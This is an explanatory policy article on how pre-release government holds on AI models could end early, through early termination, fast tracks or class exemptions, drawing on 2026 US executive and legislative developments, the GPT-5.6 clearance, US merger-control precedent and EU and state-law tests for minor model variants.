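# Early termination and fast-track clearance of pre-release AI holds

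## What a pre-release hold is and how a release can leave it early

A pre-release hold is a set period during which a developer waits to release an artificial intelligence (AI) model so that a government may examine it. A law may require the hold, or the developer may agree to it. Examiners use the time to learn what the model can do, for example whether it could help someone break into computer systems, and whether its safeguards would prevent that. Safeguards are the filters, refusals, monitoring and access limits that a developer uses to stop misuse.

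After releasing a large model, a developer may release a smaller and cheaper version, a version with an added feature, or a fix for a filter that someone has learned to bypass. Some of these releases contain much less to examine than others, but a fixed-length hold delays them all equally, which is the reason for letting some leave early. The candidates are models that reviewers judge to be low-risk, minor variants (releases built from an already reviewed model and said to differ from it too little to need a new full review), and safety patches (changes to a released model, its instructions or its safeguards, made to remove a known danger).

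Few people have written about ending AI holds early, so much of the reasoning has to come from older fields in which a government makes private parties wait, chiefly merger control and the approval of drugs and medical devices. That reasoning may not carry over to AI.

### Three ways out of a hold

Early termination is a reviewer's decision, in a single case, to end a hold before its full period has run. The term comes from US merger control, where the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 makes the parties to large mergers notify the government and wait. The agencies can end the wait early if a deal raises no concerns. A fast track is a separate, quicker review for releases that meet stated conditions. A class exemption is a rule that frees a whole category of releases from the hold without case-by-case review. All three differ from the lapse of a deadline, when a hold ends because the time has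 run out, whether or not anyone has reached a view.

Suppose a government has 30 days to examine each new model before its release. If the examiners finish their tests on the ninth day, find nothing that worries them and tell the developer to go ahead, the hold ends by early termination. Some months later, the developer has a smaller version of the same model ready. If the rules provide a ten-day review for versions of models already examined, and this version meets the conditions, it goes through a fast track. If the rules exempt such versions altogether, the developer can release it without a review, and the examiners may not learn of it until it is public.

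Early termination and class exemptions differ mostly in when someone judges a release and on what information. An examiner who ends a hold early can examine the actual model, while an official who drafts a class exemption has to judge future releases from a description of the category. A mistaken early termination releases one model, but a badly drafted exemption releases every model that fits its wording until someone amends it. An exemption also tends to let developers decide whether their own releases qualify, which is a conflict of interest. A fast track falls between the two because its conditions are general but an examiner still reviews each case.

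Early termination in the strict sense also requires a hold of known length and someone with the authority to end it. The current US arrangement is vague about both.

### Executive Order 14409

No federal statute imposes a pre-release hold. The current arrangement is based on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and which was published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to such models before release.

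The access is to last "for a period of up to 30 days". An earlier, unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90, according to *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The words "up to" set no minimum, so a developer that opens its model to the government nine days before release satisfies the wording. The order contains no test for finishing early, names no official who may declare the examination complete, and doesn't say what happens if the examiners still have questions on the thirtieth day. In merger control, by contrast, regulators can extend the waiting period by issuing a "second request", a demand for more information.

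The 30 days run up to the date the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", a group that the developer and the government choose together and that gets early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. Public release comes later, and the order sets no length for the interval between the two. A developer could therefore finish its 30 days, or cut them to ten, and still face an open-ended wait while only the partners had the model.

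The order's closest equivalent to an early exit comes before a hold begins. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides after consulting other officials, and no hold applies to a model that falls below the threshold. The test is based on capability, but developers cannot easily apply it themselves because the benchmarks are classified. The law firm Cooley, in *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models*, contrasted these benchmarks with the public risk tiers of the European Union's AI Act.

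The order contains no rule on whether a model built from a covered frontier model is itself covered, or whether a developer that has gone through the review once should repeat it after retraining. The patches it mentions are corrections to ordinary software, which a new clearinghouse is to help distribute after AI tools have found the flaws. It gives no guidance to a developer that wants to repair a dangerous gap in its own model's safeguards.

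The order does not require anyone to take part, either. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The order does not ban such requirements, however, because section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws. In June, for instance, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

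The framework followed in August, and the White House chose not to publish it. Outsiders know its contents largely through Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on people whom officials had briefed. According to these people, the framework covers closed models, whose developers keep control of the underlying files, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

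The framework does not cover open models, whose files anyone can download. This is in effect a large class exemption based on how a developer distributes a model, so nobody has to show that the model is low-risk or similar to one already reviewed. Axios' sources also expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. This timing affects early exit because examiners who see a nearly finished model can be more confident that they tested what the public will get, and so have less need to recheck small late changes. The pressure to end the hold early is also greatest at this stage, because the company could otherwise be selling the model. An examination that began months before would delay the release less, but the examiners would learn less about the final version.

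A second set of voluntary promises does not add a hold, because none of the commitments with deadlines makes a release wait for the government. Six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" in September. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) described it as keeping the United States to a self-regulatory approach. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) set out the deadlines that followed in December. Each company must form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the year. Minimum internal standards and a board-level compliance review are due by the end of January 2027.

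### The clearance of GPT-5.6

The first visible case of a model leaving government review predates the framework. On 25 June 2026, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* that the White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said the government made the request because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability and because the administration wanted to be sure that companies had adequate safeguards for such models.

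The limited preview began on 26 June, and the government approved access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. OpenAI said publicly that it was starting this way at the government's request. It did not think such a process should become the long-term default, because it kept the tools from developers, cyber defenders and others who needed them. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees in a memo that he hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later".

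The preview lasted about that long, thirteen days. On 8 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the end of the restrictions, citing a source who confirmed that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) described three versions: Sol, the most powerful; Luna, built for speed; and Terra, in between.

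The thirteen-day restriction on GPT-5.6 ended early only in a loose sense, in that officials looked at a single case and let the restriction end sooner than it might have. Thirteen days is well under the executive order's 30-day ceiling, but that ceiling applies to the time before trusted partners get a model, and trusted partners already had GPT-5.6. Nobody had announced a fixed period for the stage it was in. The examination also can't be measured by the thirteen days, because officials could preview the model's abilities before the restriction began, for a period no one has made public.

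The grounds for clearing the model are harder to establish. Axios' source said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced AI models, had carried out additional testing, and that OpenAI had sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Altman said afterwards that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the discussions, but did not describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). None of these accounts gives a test result or a standard the model had to meet.

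So an outsider cannot tell why the hold ended. CAISI may have found that GPT-5.6 was less dangerous than officials had feared, in which case they released a model they judged low-risk. Or it may have found real problems, and the hold ended once OpenAI had fixed them. Altman's remark about changes suggests the second, though "many changes" could mean anything from a rebuilt filter to a reworded usage policy. Later developers can therefore learn very little from this precedent about how to get a short hold.

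The White House denied that there had been any clearance. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios, adding that decisions on the timing and scope of releases belonged entirely to the companies. On this view, there was no decision and therefore no grounds to disclose. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, disagreed, writing that the clearance had formalised a practice of government approval. The official is right about the law, but Altman had announced that OpenAI was giving up a planned open launch because the government had asked it to, and the company then waited until officials were satisfied. That wait was a hold even though OpenAI had agreed to it, and someone in the government could end it.

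Terra and Luna, lower tiers of the same family, were held along with Sol. Reports of the clearance mention no separate, quicker route for the weaker versions. There may have been little need for one, since all three were launching together. Such a route would matter more when a developer releases a smaller version months after the flagship has cleared.

Altman told CNBC that testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next model to go through much more smoothly because both sides now knew how to go about it. Clearing a hold faster because of familiarity is also a form of early exit, but it favours developers that have been through the process before.

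### Bills before Congress

Six members of the House, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, want to replace the voluntary arrangement with law. They introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Trahan has since put forward a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. The July text still shows how legislators might distinguish a new model from a variant, which the executive order does not try to do.

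The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A variant therefore inherits its parent's total. If a developer trains a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and then uses a further 10<sup>23</sup>, about a three-thousandth as many, to adapt it for legal work, the adapted version has a total of 3.001 × 10<sup>26</sup> and is a frontier model in its own right. The bill does not exempt variants whose modification took little computing power.

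Whether the developer must publish a new transparency report depends on what the change does. The developer must publish one for a frontier model that is new or that "includes a substantial modification", and it must cover, among other things, the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The bill defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The examples are a new fine-tuning capability, the release of the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) and a new feature.

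This definition's examples all concern how a model reaches users, so it is not obvious how the definition applies to a model that a developer retrains and offers through the same service. Such a model might count as "new", but the bill does not define that word. The definition is also partly circular. A modification is substantial if it calls for a risk assessment, but in many cases a developer would have to do some assessing to find out whether it does. The drafters seem to have seen this difficulty, since they gave a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write criteria. Each large developer would also have to describe its own process for deciding what is substantial.

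A safety patch would often fall on the lighter side of this line, because tightening a refusal or closing a gap in a filter adds no feature and opens no new access. But the text makes no express exception for patches, and a patch that involved retraining the model would raise the same doubt about what counts as "new".

The reporting duty does not create a hold, because a developer may publish its report "before, or concurrently with" deployment. If a deployment is confidential for security reasons, the developer can send the report to the Under Secretary and delay publication. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation. The organisation would report on the adequacy of the company's risk management at least every six months, regardless of release dates.

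Elsewhere, the July bill does provide for early exit from government orders, which expire after 45 or 90 days. Officials must rescind an order once the risk has passed, whereas the executive order's "up to 30 days" is not tied to any finding about danger. However, the government would have had some reason to issue such an order. A routine hold applies to models that nobody yet has a particular reason to suspect, so there may be no identified risk whose passing could end it.

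Two stronger proposals arrived in early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December as part of what his office called a major AI safety package, according to the Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published an outline of their legislation on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and followed it with a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

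The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations would do the evaluation. Under a fixed-length hold, the developer knows the latest date it can release the model, and early termination makes that date earlier. When release depends on approval, the developer has to wait for a decision, so a quick approval serves the same purpose as early termination. An understaffed agency can then delay a harmless model as long as a dangerous one, unless the law sets a deadline or provides a lighter procedure for easy cases.

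The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, including deployment within the company. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators who had followed a model's development would presumably need less time for the final review, and could readily judge whether a new version differed much from the last. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the power to issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately.

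Hashim and colleagues' comparison does not cover how the bills would treat a minor variant or an urgent patch. A licensing law that counted every update as a new model would burden developers and the agency far more than one that counted only new training runs.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes negotiations over a similar Senate draft from September, including a legal duty of care for AI firms, a power to block unsafe models, and a clause overriding state AI laws.

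### What OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed

Government restrictions held back two companies in June, and both proposed schemes of their own that month. OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework would make evaluation mandatory and set a deadline for it, but would give the government no power to block a release. The deadline would cap the wait, much as the executive order does. Unlike under a licence, evaluators could not keep the model back after the deadline, even if they had found something alarming or had not finished. Ending the evaluation early would save the developer some days, and the public would lose less protection than under a scheme that allowed refusal, because the remaining days could not have led to one.

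The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique that cites the blueprint, warned that federal oversight still lacks much of what it needs, including evaluation methods, ways of measuring loss of control, and a body of certified assessors. The institute expected these to take years to develop, and feared that Congress would override state laws before then and leave a gap. The same shortage affects any rule on early exit, because a reviewer who wants to end a hold on the grounds that a model is low-risk needs an accepted way of showing that it is.

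Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, also from June, goes further than OpenAI's blueprint because it would let the government block a model or revoke its release. In October a confidential draft bill based on the framework reached the press. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarised its terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each company and its models, and the companies might pay them. The evaluators would have 72 hours after completing an assessment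 to report an imminent risk.

Most models would never meet a threshold that high, so the government would have no ground for stopping them, and developers of low-risk models would have little need to ask for early release. Variants and patches would benefit in the same way, without any special category. However, officials would have to be able to show an imminent danger before they could act, and a hold exists largely to give them time to find out whether there is one.

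Safety advocates attacked the draft for similar reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, wrote that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. Anthropic has since said it will revise the text, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

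## The case for ending a hold once reviewers find no concern

If examiners finish their planned tests on the ninth day of a thirty-day hold and have no further questions, the remaining twenty-one days add nothing to safety, but the developer still loses sales and the public still goes without the model. This is the main reason for letting a reviewer end an individual hold early. The FRONTIER Act's duty to rescind an order once the risk has passed rests on a similar idea.

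OpenAI made a similar argument in June when it complained about limited access to GPT-5.6, but it objected to the whole restriction rather than to the days left after testing. The fully developed version of the argument comes from US merger control, where officials have ended thousands of waiting periods early.

Waiting also harms outsiders. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps the people who repair them, but they can't use it until the hold ends. Even the trusted partners under Executive Order 14409 have to wait.

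Early termination also lets legislators set a longer maximum hold. Suppose nine models in ten need ten days of testing and the tenth needs forty. If every model is held for a fixed twenty days, nine developers wait ten days longer than necessary, and the tenth model is released after half the testing it needs. With a forty-day maximum and early termination, all ten models are fully tested, and their combined wait falls from 200 days to 130. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on examiners being able to tell when they have finished. But without early termination, any fixed period will be too long for most models or too short for a few.

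Early termination does not in itself free reviewers for hard cases, because examiners are free once they finish their work, whether or not the developer may then release the model. A formal decision to end the hold adds a little work, since someone has to take responsibility for it. But early termination may change the order in which officials work. They have more reason to separate the easy cases from the hard ones in the first few days if developers can ask for an early answer than if officials can simply let a deadline pass. Closing an easy case early could also free a high-security test environment for another model.

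### How a merger leaves its waiting period early

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Department of Justice share responsibility for reviewing US mergers. Under the HSR Act, in title 15 of the U.S. Code, the waiting period is 30 days, or 15 if the buyer is offering shareholders cash for their stock (a cash tender offer). The period starts when both agencies have received the completed forms. They then confer, and one takes on the analysis.

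The Act allows the two agencies to end the wait "in individual cases", and section 803.11 of the premerger rules sets out the procedure. Any party that has filed may ask in writing, and the agencies may also act on their own initiative. Before they grant a request, they must have all the required notifications, and must either have received any further information they asked for or have decided they need none. Both must also have concluded that neither intends to take further action within the waiting period.

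A second request automatically denies any pending request for early termination, but the wait can still end early. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the investigating agency sometimes decides after issuing a second request that it need not act further, and ends the wait before the parties have fully complied.

A grant takes effect when officials tell the requesting party by email or telephone. The rule sets no timetable. When asked how fast a grant might come, Gillis (2016), an FTC staff member, said only that it could come at any time during the waiting period.

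Both agencies must agree to shorten the wait, although either can lengthen it by issuing a second request. The Act gives no reason for this, but a likely one is that either agency can go to court to stop a merger. If one could end the wait by itself, the parties might close the deal before the other had decided whether to sue. Normally only one agency analyzes the merger, so the other's agreement probably serves mostly to confirm that it has no separate concern.

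The agencies must promptly publish each grant of early termination. A Federal Register (2026) notice of grants made from 1 April lists the date, transaction number and parties, and states that neither agency intends to act on the deals during the waiting period. It doesn't give reasons or describe the markets involved. The Federal Trade Commission also keeps an online list of more than 27,000 entries. Because the law otherwise keeps merger filings confidential, a company that asks for early termination accepts some publicity in return for faster clearance.

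When officials grant early termination, they state only their plans for the rest of the waiting period and do not approve the deal. The Act provides that nothing they do or fail to do under it bars a later case against the same deal. The agencies do bring such cases. The Federal Trade Commission's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2020* describes one proceeding to undo Axon's completed purchase of VieVu, a rival maker of police body cameras, and another to undo Altria's completed purchase of 35 per cent of the e-cigarette company JUUL. The agencies would have had the same power to sue whether or not either deal had left a waiting period early.

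This limited effect makes early termination easier to grant. An official only has to certify that the agencies see no reason to use the remaining days, not that the merger is harmless. If the official is wrong, the government can still try to stop the deal later, though it has lost its best chance to do so.

### The business-reason test and its end in 1982

In the first years of the programme, a party whose deal raised no concern usually also had to show "some special business reason" for closing early, according to the *Formal Interpretation Under 16 C.F.R. § 803.30 Concerning Early Termination*, which Federal Trade Commission staff issued in April 1979. The examples were financing that might fall through during the wait, a weak firm that needed cash quickly, and contracts that prolonged uncertainty might endanger. The staff suggested that applicants explain why they could not have filed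 sooner. The staff read the words "in individual cases" to mean that the agencies should not grant early termination routinely.

The test made some sense, because handling a request takes officials' time, and a party that loses nothing by waiting has a weak claim to that time. But it also let officials delay a deal after they had learned everything they wanted to know about it.

A takeover fight in early 1982 showed how waiting periods could favour one side. General Cinema, a soft-drink bottler and cinema operator, had notified the agencies that it might buy up to 49.9 per cent of Heublein, which sold spirits and ran Kentucky Fried Chicken. Its waiting period ended on 6 March. Heublein responded by seeking up to 49.9 per cent of General Cinema, but it had filed only on 2 March and faced a wait until 2 April. For almost four weeks, only General Cinema would be able to buy the other company's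 shares.

Heublein asked for early termination. The FTC's Bureau of Competition had no concern about the effect on competition, but it refused because Heublein had shown no special business reason and because the bureau wanted to stay neutral in a contested takeover. The commissioners declined to reverse the decision.

Heublein sued, and in *Heublein, Inc. v. FTC* (1982), Chief Judge Clarie of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut found that the refusal had probably exceeded the Commission's authority. Congress had created the waiting period so that the agencies could assess a deal's effect on competition, and they had already done so. Refusing on an unrelated ground therefore served no governmental purpose under the Act. Clarie also rejected the appeal to neutrality, because the refusal left one side free to buy while the other could not. The ruling concerned a temporary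 restraining order, so he decided only that Heublein was likely to win.

Five months later the agencies dropped the test. The Federal Trade Commission's *Formal Interpretation Pursuant to § 803.30 of the Premerger Notification Rules*, dated 20 August 1982, said they would "normally grant" early termination if at least one party had asked in writing, all parties had filed everything required, and both agencies had decided not to take enforcement action during the waiting period. Applicants no longer had to explain why they were in a hurry. The agencies wrote that experience showed they could grant more requests without weakening enforcement. They did not mention Heublein, but the Federal Trade Commission's *Seventh Annual Report to Congress* (1984) described the change as a liberalisation that followed the court's decision.

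Requests nearly doubled, from 341 in 1982 to 643 in 1983, and grants rose from 255 to 599. The report concluded that the new standard worked well for the agencies and that businesses liked it, though the agencies were assessing their own policy.

The 1982 standard turns the argument against wasted waiting into a rule by putting the burden on the government to have some use for the remaining days. Heublein could make that argument in court because everyone agreed on the purpose of the waiting period. A developer held under an AI rule with no stated purpose would find it much harder to show that officials had finished.

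### What the merger figures show

The table below draws on the 1984 report, the Federal Trade Commission's *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 1998* and the 2020 report. It counts transactions, most of which involve two filings, one from each side. In 2020, the agencies received 3,249 filings for 1,637 transactions.

| Year | Transactions reported | Early termination requested | Granted | Share of requests granted | Second requests |
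|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 1,128 | 643 | 599 | 93.2% | 48 |
| 1998 | 4,728 | 4,323 | about 3,230 | 74.8% | 125 |
| 2011 | 1,450 | 1,157 | 888 | 76.8% | 55 |
| 2014 | 1,663 | 1,274 | 1,020 | 80.1% | 51 |
| 2017 | 2,052 | 1,552 | 1,220 | 78.6% | 51 |
| 2019 | 2,089 | 1,507 | 1,107 | 73.5% | 61 |
| 2020 | 1,637 | 1,133 | 861 | 76.0% | 48 |

All rows cover fiscal years ending on 30 September, except 1983, which covers a calendar year. The 2019 row uses figures from the appendix to the 2020 report because the report's main text seems to repeat the 2018 figures by mistake. Between 1998 and 2011, Congress raised the minimum size of a reportable deal from $15 million to $50 million, with later adjustments, so many smaller deals no longer had to be reported.

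Early termination can work on a large scale. From 2011 to 2020 the agencies granted 10,153 of 12,947 requests for it, or 78 per cent. In the same period they issued 508 second requests, in about 3 per cent of the deals where they could have done so. Officials evidently found little to pursue in most deals, and holding all of them for the full 30 days would have delayed thousands of transactions that the agencies had no plans to challenge.

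They also show that the agencies did not give early release to every deal they had decided not to investigate further. In those ten years the agencies did not grant 2,794 requests for early termination, more than five times the number of second requests they issued. Even if every deal that drew a second request had also asked for early termination, more than 2,200 of the ungranted requests came from deals that drew no second request. Some of these parties may have withdrawn. In other cases officials may have needed the whole period, or may not have decided in time. The 1984 report noted that the waiting period sometimes ran out before the agencies could act on a request, and it counted those requests as denied. An ungranted request is therefore poor evidence that anyone suspected the deal.

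It is harder to judge from the figures how well officials reviewed the deals. Second requests stayed between 45 and 61 a year throughout the decade, while reported transactions rose from 1,326 in 2013 to 2,111 in 2018. The additional deals may have been mostly harmless, or the agencies may have had the staff for about fifty full investigations a year and chosen the worst fifty deals, however many were reported.

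Commissioners argued over a similar pattern in 1984. The share of deals that drew a second request had fallen from 12.6 per cent in 1979 to 4.3 per cent in 1983, and the FTC's report suggested that the programme might be deterring illegal mergers. Commissioner Michael Pertschuk dismissed this in a separate statement as a "Panglossian vision" and cited press reports that the Reagan administration's relaxed attitude was encouraging large acquisitions. The falling rate was consistent with both explanations, so the counts could not be used to choose between them.

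Measuring the quality of review would require tracking the deals whose reviews ended early and finding out how many later raised prices or shut out competitors. The annual counts don't include that information, and a high grant rate doesn't show whether reviewers were careful. The counts also omit how many days each grant saved, so they can't be used to measure the benefit.

The comparable figures end there because the agencies suspended early termination in 2021. *Early Termination's Termination*, from the American Action Forum, reported that there were almost no grants in the first full year after that. The April 2026 notice shows that the practice has since resumed.

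### How far the precedent carries over to AI

Merger reviewers begin with evidence. The HSR Act requires the FTC to design a form containing what the agencies need to judge whether a deal may break the antitrust laws, and according to the 1998 report, much of the information for a first evaluation arrives with the filing. Someone with authority at the company must certify the form, and a firm that breaks the rules risks a fine for each day of violation. In 1998 the Loewen Group, a funeral company, agreed to pay $500,000 to settle charges that it had bought shares in a competitor before notifying the agencies. The markets usually already exist, so officials can also compare the filing with what customers and rivals tell them.

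A model examiner starts with much less information than an official reviewing a merger. The developer can hand over its own test results, but the examiner still has to run the model and decide what to test and how thoroughly. When a merger official has no more questions, it's usually because the documents have answered them. An examiner may have no more questions because the model is harmless, in which case ending the hold makes sense. But the tests may also have been too few or too easy to reveal what the model can do, and ending the hold then could be a serious mistake.

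An AI rule could narrow this gap by borrowing from the merger system. The government could require developers to submit a certified file at the start of the hold, with their test results and a description of the safeguards, so that examiners could spend the hold checking and extending that work. The executive order does not require such a file. The government could also set a list of tests in advance and allow early termination only after examiners had completed all of them, so that the decision rested on completed work rather than an absence of concerns.

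The requirement that both agencies agree would also need adapting. Two named agencies can settle a merger request with a short conversation, but no single office is in charge of AI reviews. If ending a hold early requires the consent of an unspecified group, any office can delay it by not answering. A workable rule would name the offices that must agree. It might also copy the merger arrangement, in which either agency can ask for more time but both must agree to end the wait early.

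The wording of merger notices would suit AI rather well. Such a notice for GPT-5.6 would have stated only that officials did not intend to take further action during the hold, so it would not have contradicted the White House's denial that it had cleared the model. It would also have put the model's name and a date on the public record. It would not have explained why officials were satisfied, which is a weakness of the merger system too.

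The merger precedent is least helpful where a mistake cannot be corrected. Congress created the merger waiting period because mergers are difficult to undo. An early annual report, later quoted by the Federal Trade Commission, said one of the Act's aims was to end "the problem of unscrambling the assets" after a court had ruled against a deal. Before the Act, companies often closed doubtful mergers and kept the profits during years of litigation. Challenging a completed deal is still slow. The FTC filed its complaint over Altria's stake in JUUL in April 2020, and the administrative trial began only in June 2021. But a court can eventually order a company to sell what it bought.

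Ending a merger waiting period early is tolerable largely because the agencies may return to the case later. But once people have downloaded a model's open weights, no developer, court or government can recall the copies. The hold is the last point at which anyone can prevent the release, so an examiner should be much surer than a merger official that the review is complete before ending the hold early.

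Many of the most capable models are hosted, meaning the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests to them. A developer can withdraw a hosted model, restrict it to certain customers or tighten its filters, perhaps within hours. In this respect, releasing a hosted model is easier to reverse than a merger. The current US framework covers only closed models, so early termination under it would apply mainly to models that developers can withdraw.

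This is a good reply, but withdrawal stops only future use. If someone has used the model to break into a hospital's computers, taking the model offline does not repair the damage, and a thief who has copied the weights still has them. Somebody also has to notice the misuse before the model can be withdrawn, which may take weeks if the misuse is quiet. And once businesses have built products on a model, the developer and the government will be reluctant to withdraw it, much as courts hesitate to break up a company that has already merged its factories and staff.

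Withdrawal also depends on someone having the power to order it. The HSR Act expressly preserves the agencies' right to sue after a waiting period ends. Export controls can restrict some AI models, as they did in June, but the executive order creates no power to withdraw a model that has passed its review. If Congress allowed early termination for hosted models, it would need to add that power and assign an office to monitor the models after release, so that the office knew when to use the power.

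## The case for exempting minor variants in advance

Early termination shortens a hold only after an examiner has opened the case. A developer that releases a dozen versions of one model in a year still has to make a dozen submissions, and the government has to find staff for each. A class exemption for minor variants would remove most of that work.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* offers a way to estimate how much work it would take to test every model in full. It is the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that covers the most advanced models, and it gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most model evaluations. Suppose a developer releases a flagship, two smaller versions and four retrained updates in a year. Testing all seven in full, one after another, would take 140 business days, and doing the same for five such developers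 would take 700. The experts who chaired the drafting expected the chapter to apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but they still wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff.

Much of this testing would repeat earlier work. If examiners have established that a flagship model gives no useful help with building a biological weapon, they will probably learn little by asking the same questions of a smaller model that scores lower on every biology test. The EU chapter reflects this reasoning in stating that its signatories "need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate".

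Holding every release for 30 days, regardless of its size, could also give developers a reason to save up changes and release them together. Examiners would then see fewer, larger releases and find it harder to tell which change had caused a problem.

An exemption needs a definition of a minor variant, and several laws and company policies already contain one. These definitions determine when a developer must publish a new report or repeat its own tests. None was written for a hold, but a hold would need to distinguish minor from major changes in much the same way.

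### The state laws

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the state's frontier AI law, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same words.

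The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, notes that the Illinois law does not define "substantial". Instead, all three states require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they decide when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Each developer therefore writes the test it applies to its own releases.

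The states put some pressure on developers to apply their tests honestly. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own framework and up to $3 million for each later one. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These measures help against developers that break their own tests, but do little about a developer that wrote a lax test and follows it.

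Congress could move the decision to the government. The FRONTIER Act would do this by having Commerce write the criteria. The Great American AI Act, an earlier discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan, would also have let officials order an extra audit after a substantial modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

A separate Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, has a more useful test. It would shield developers from some liability if they published certain safety documents, and would waive the publishing conditions if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This test depends on what the new version can do, while "substantially modified" could refer to the amount of retraining. It also compares the new version with a model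 that the developer has evaluated. Under the three state laws, the "existing frontier model" could be last month's update, which may never have been assessed.

### The European test for a similar model

The EU chapter sets out the most detailed test. A developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time, if three conditions are met. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise. Second, the new model's scores on lightweight benchmarks, for both general and dangerous capabilities, must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor increase that adds no material risk. Third, the developer must not know of any other difference, including in the safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors.

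The reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the EU's AI Office. A variant that took the lighter route has not completed that assessment, so it does not seem to qualify as the reference for the next variant. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrated the clause with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. A company training all three at once could show that Opus, the largest, is safe and apply similar mitigations to Sonnet. The test works well for smaller models like these but badly for upgrades, which developers usually release to raise the scores.

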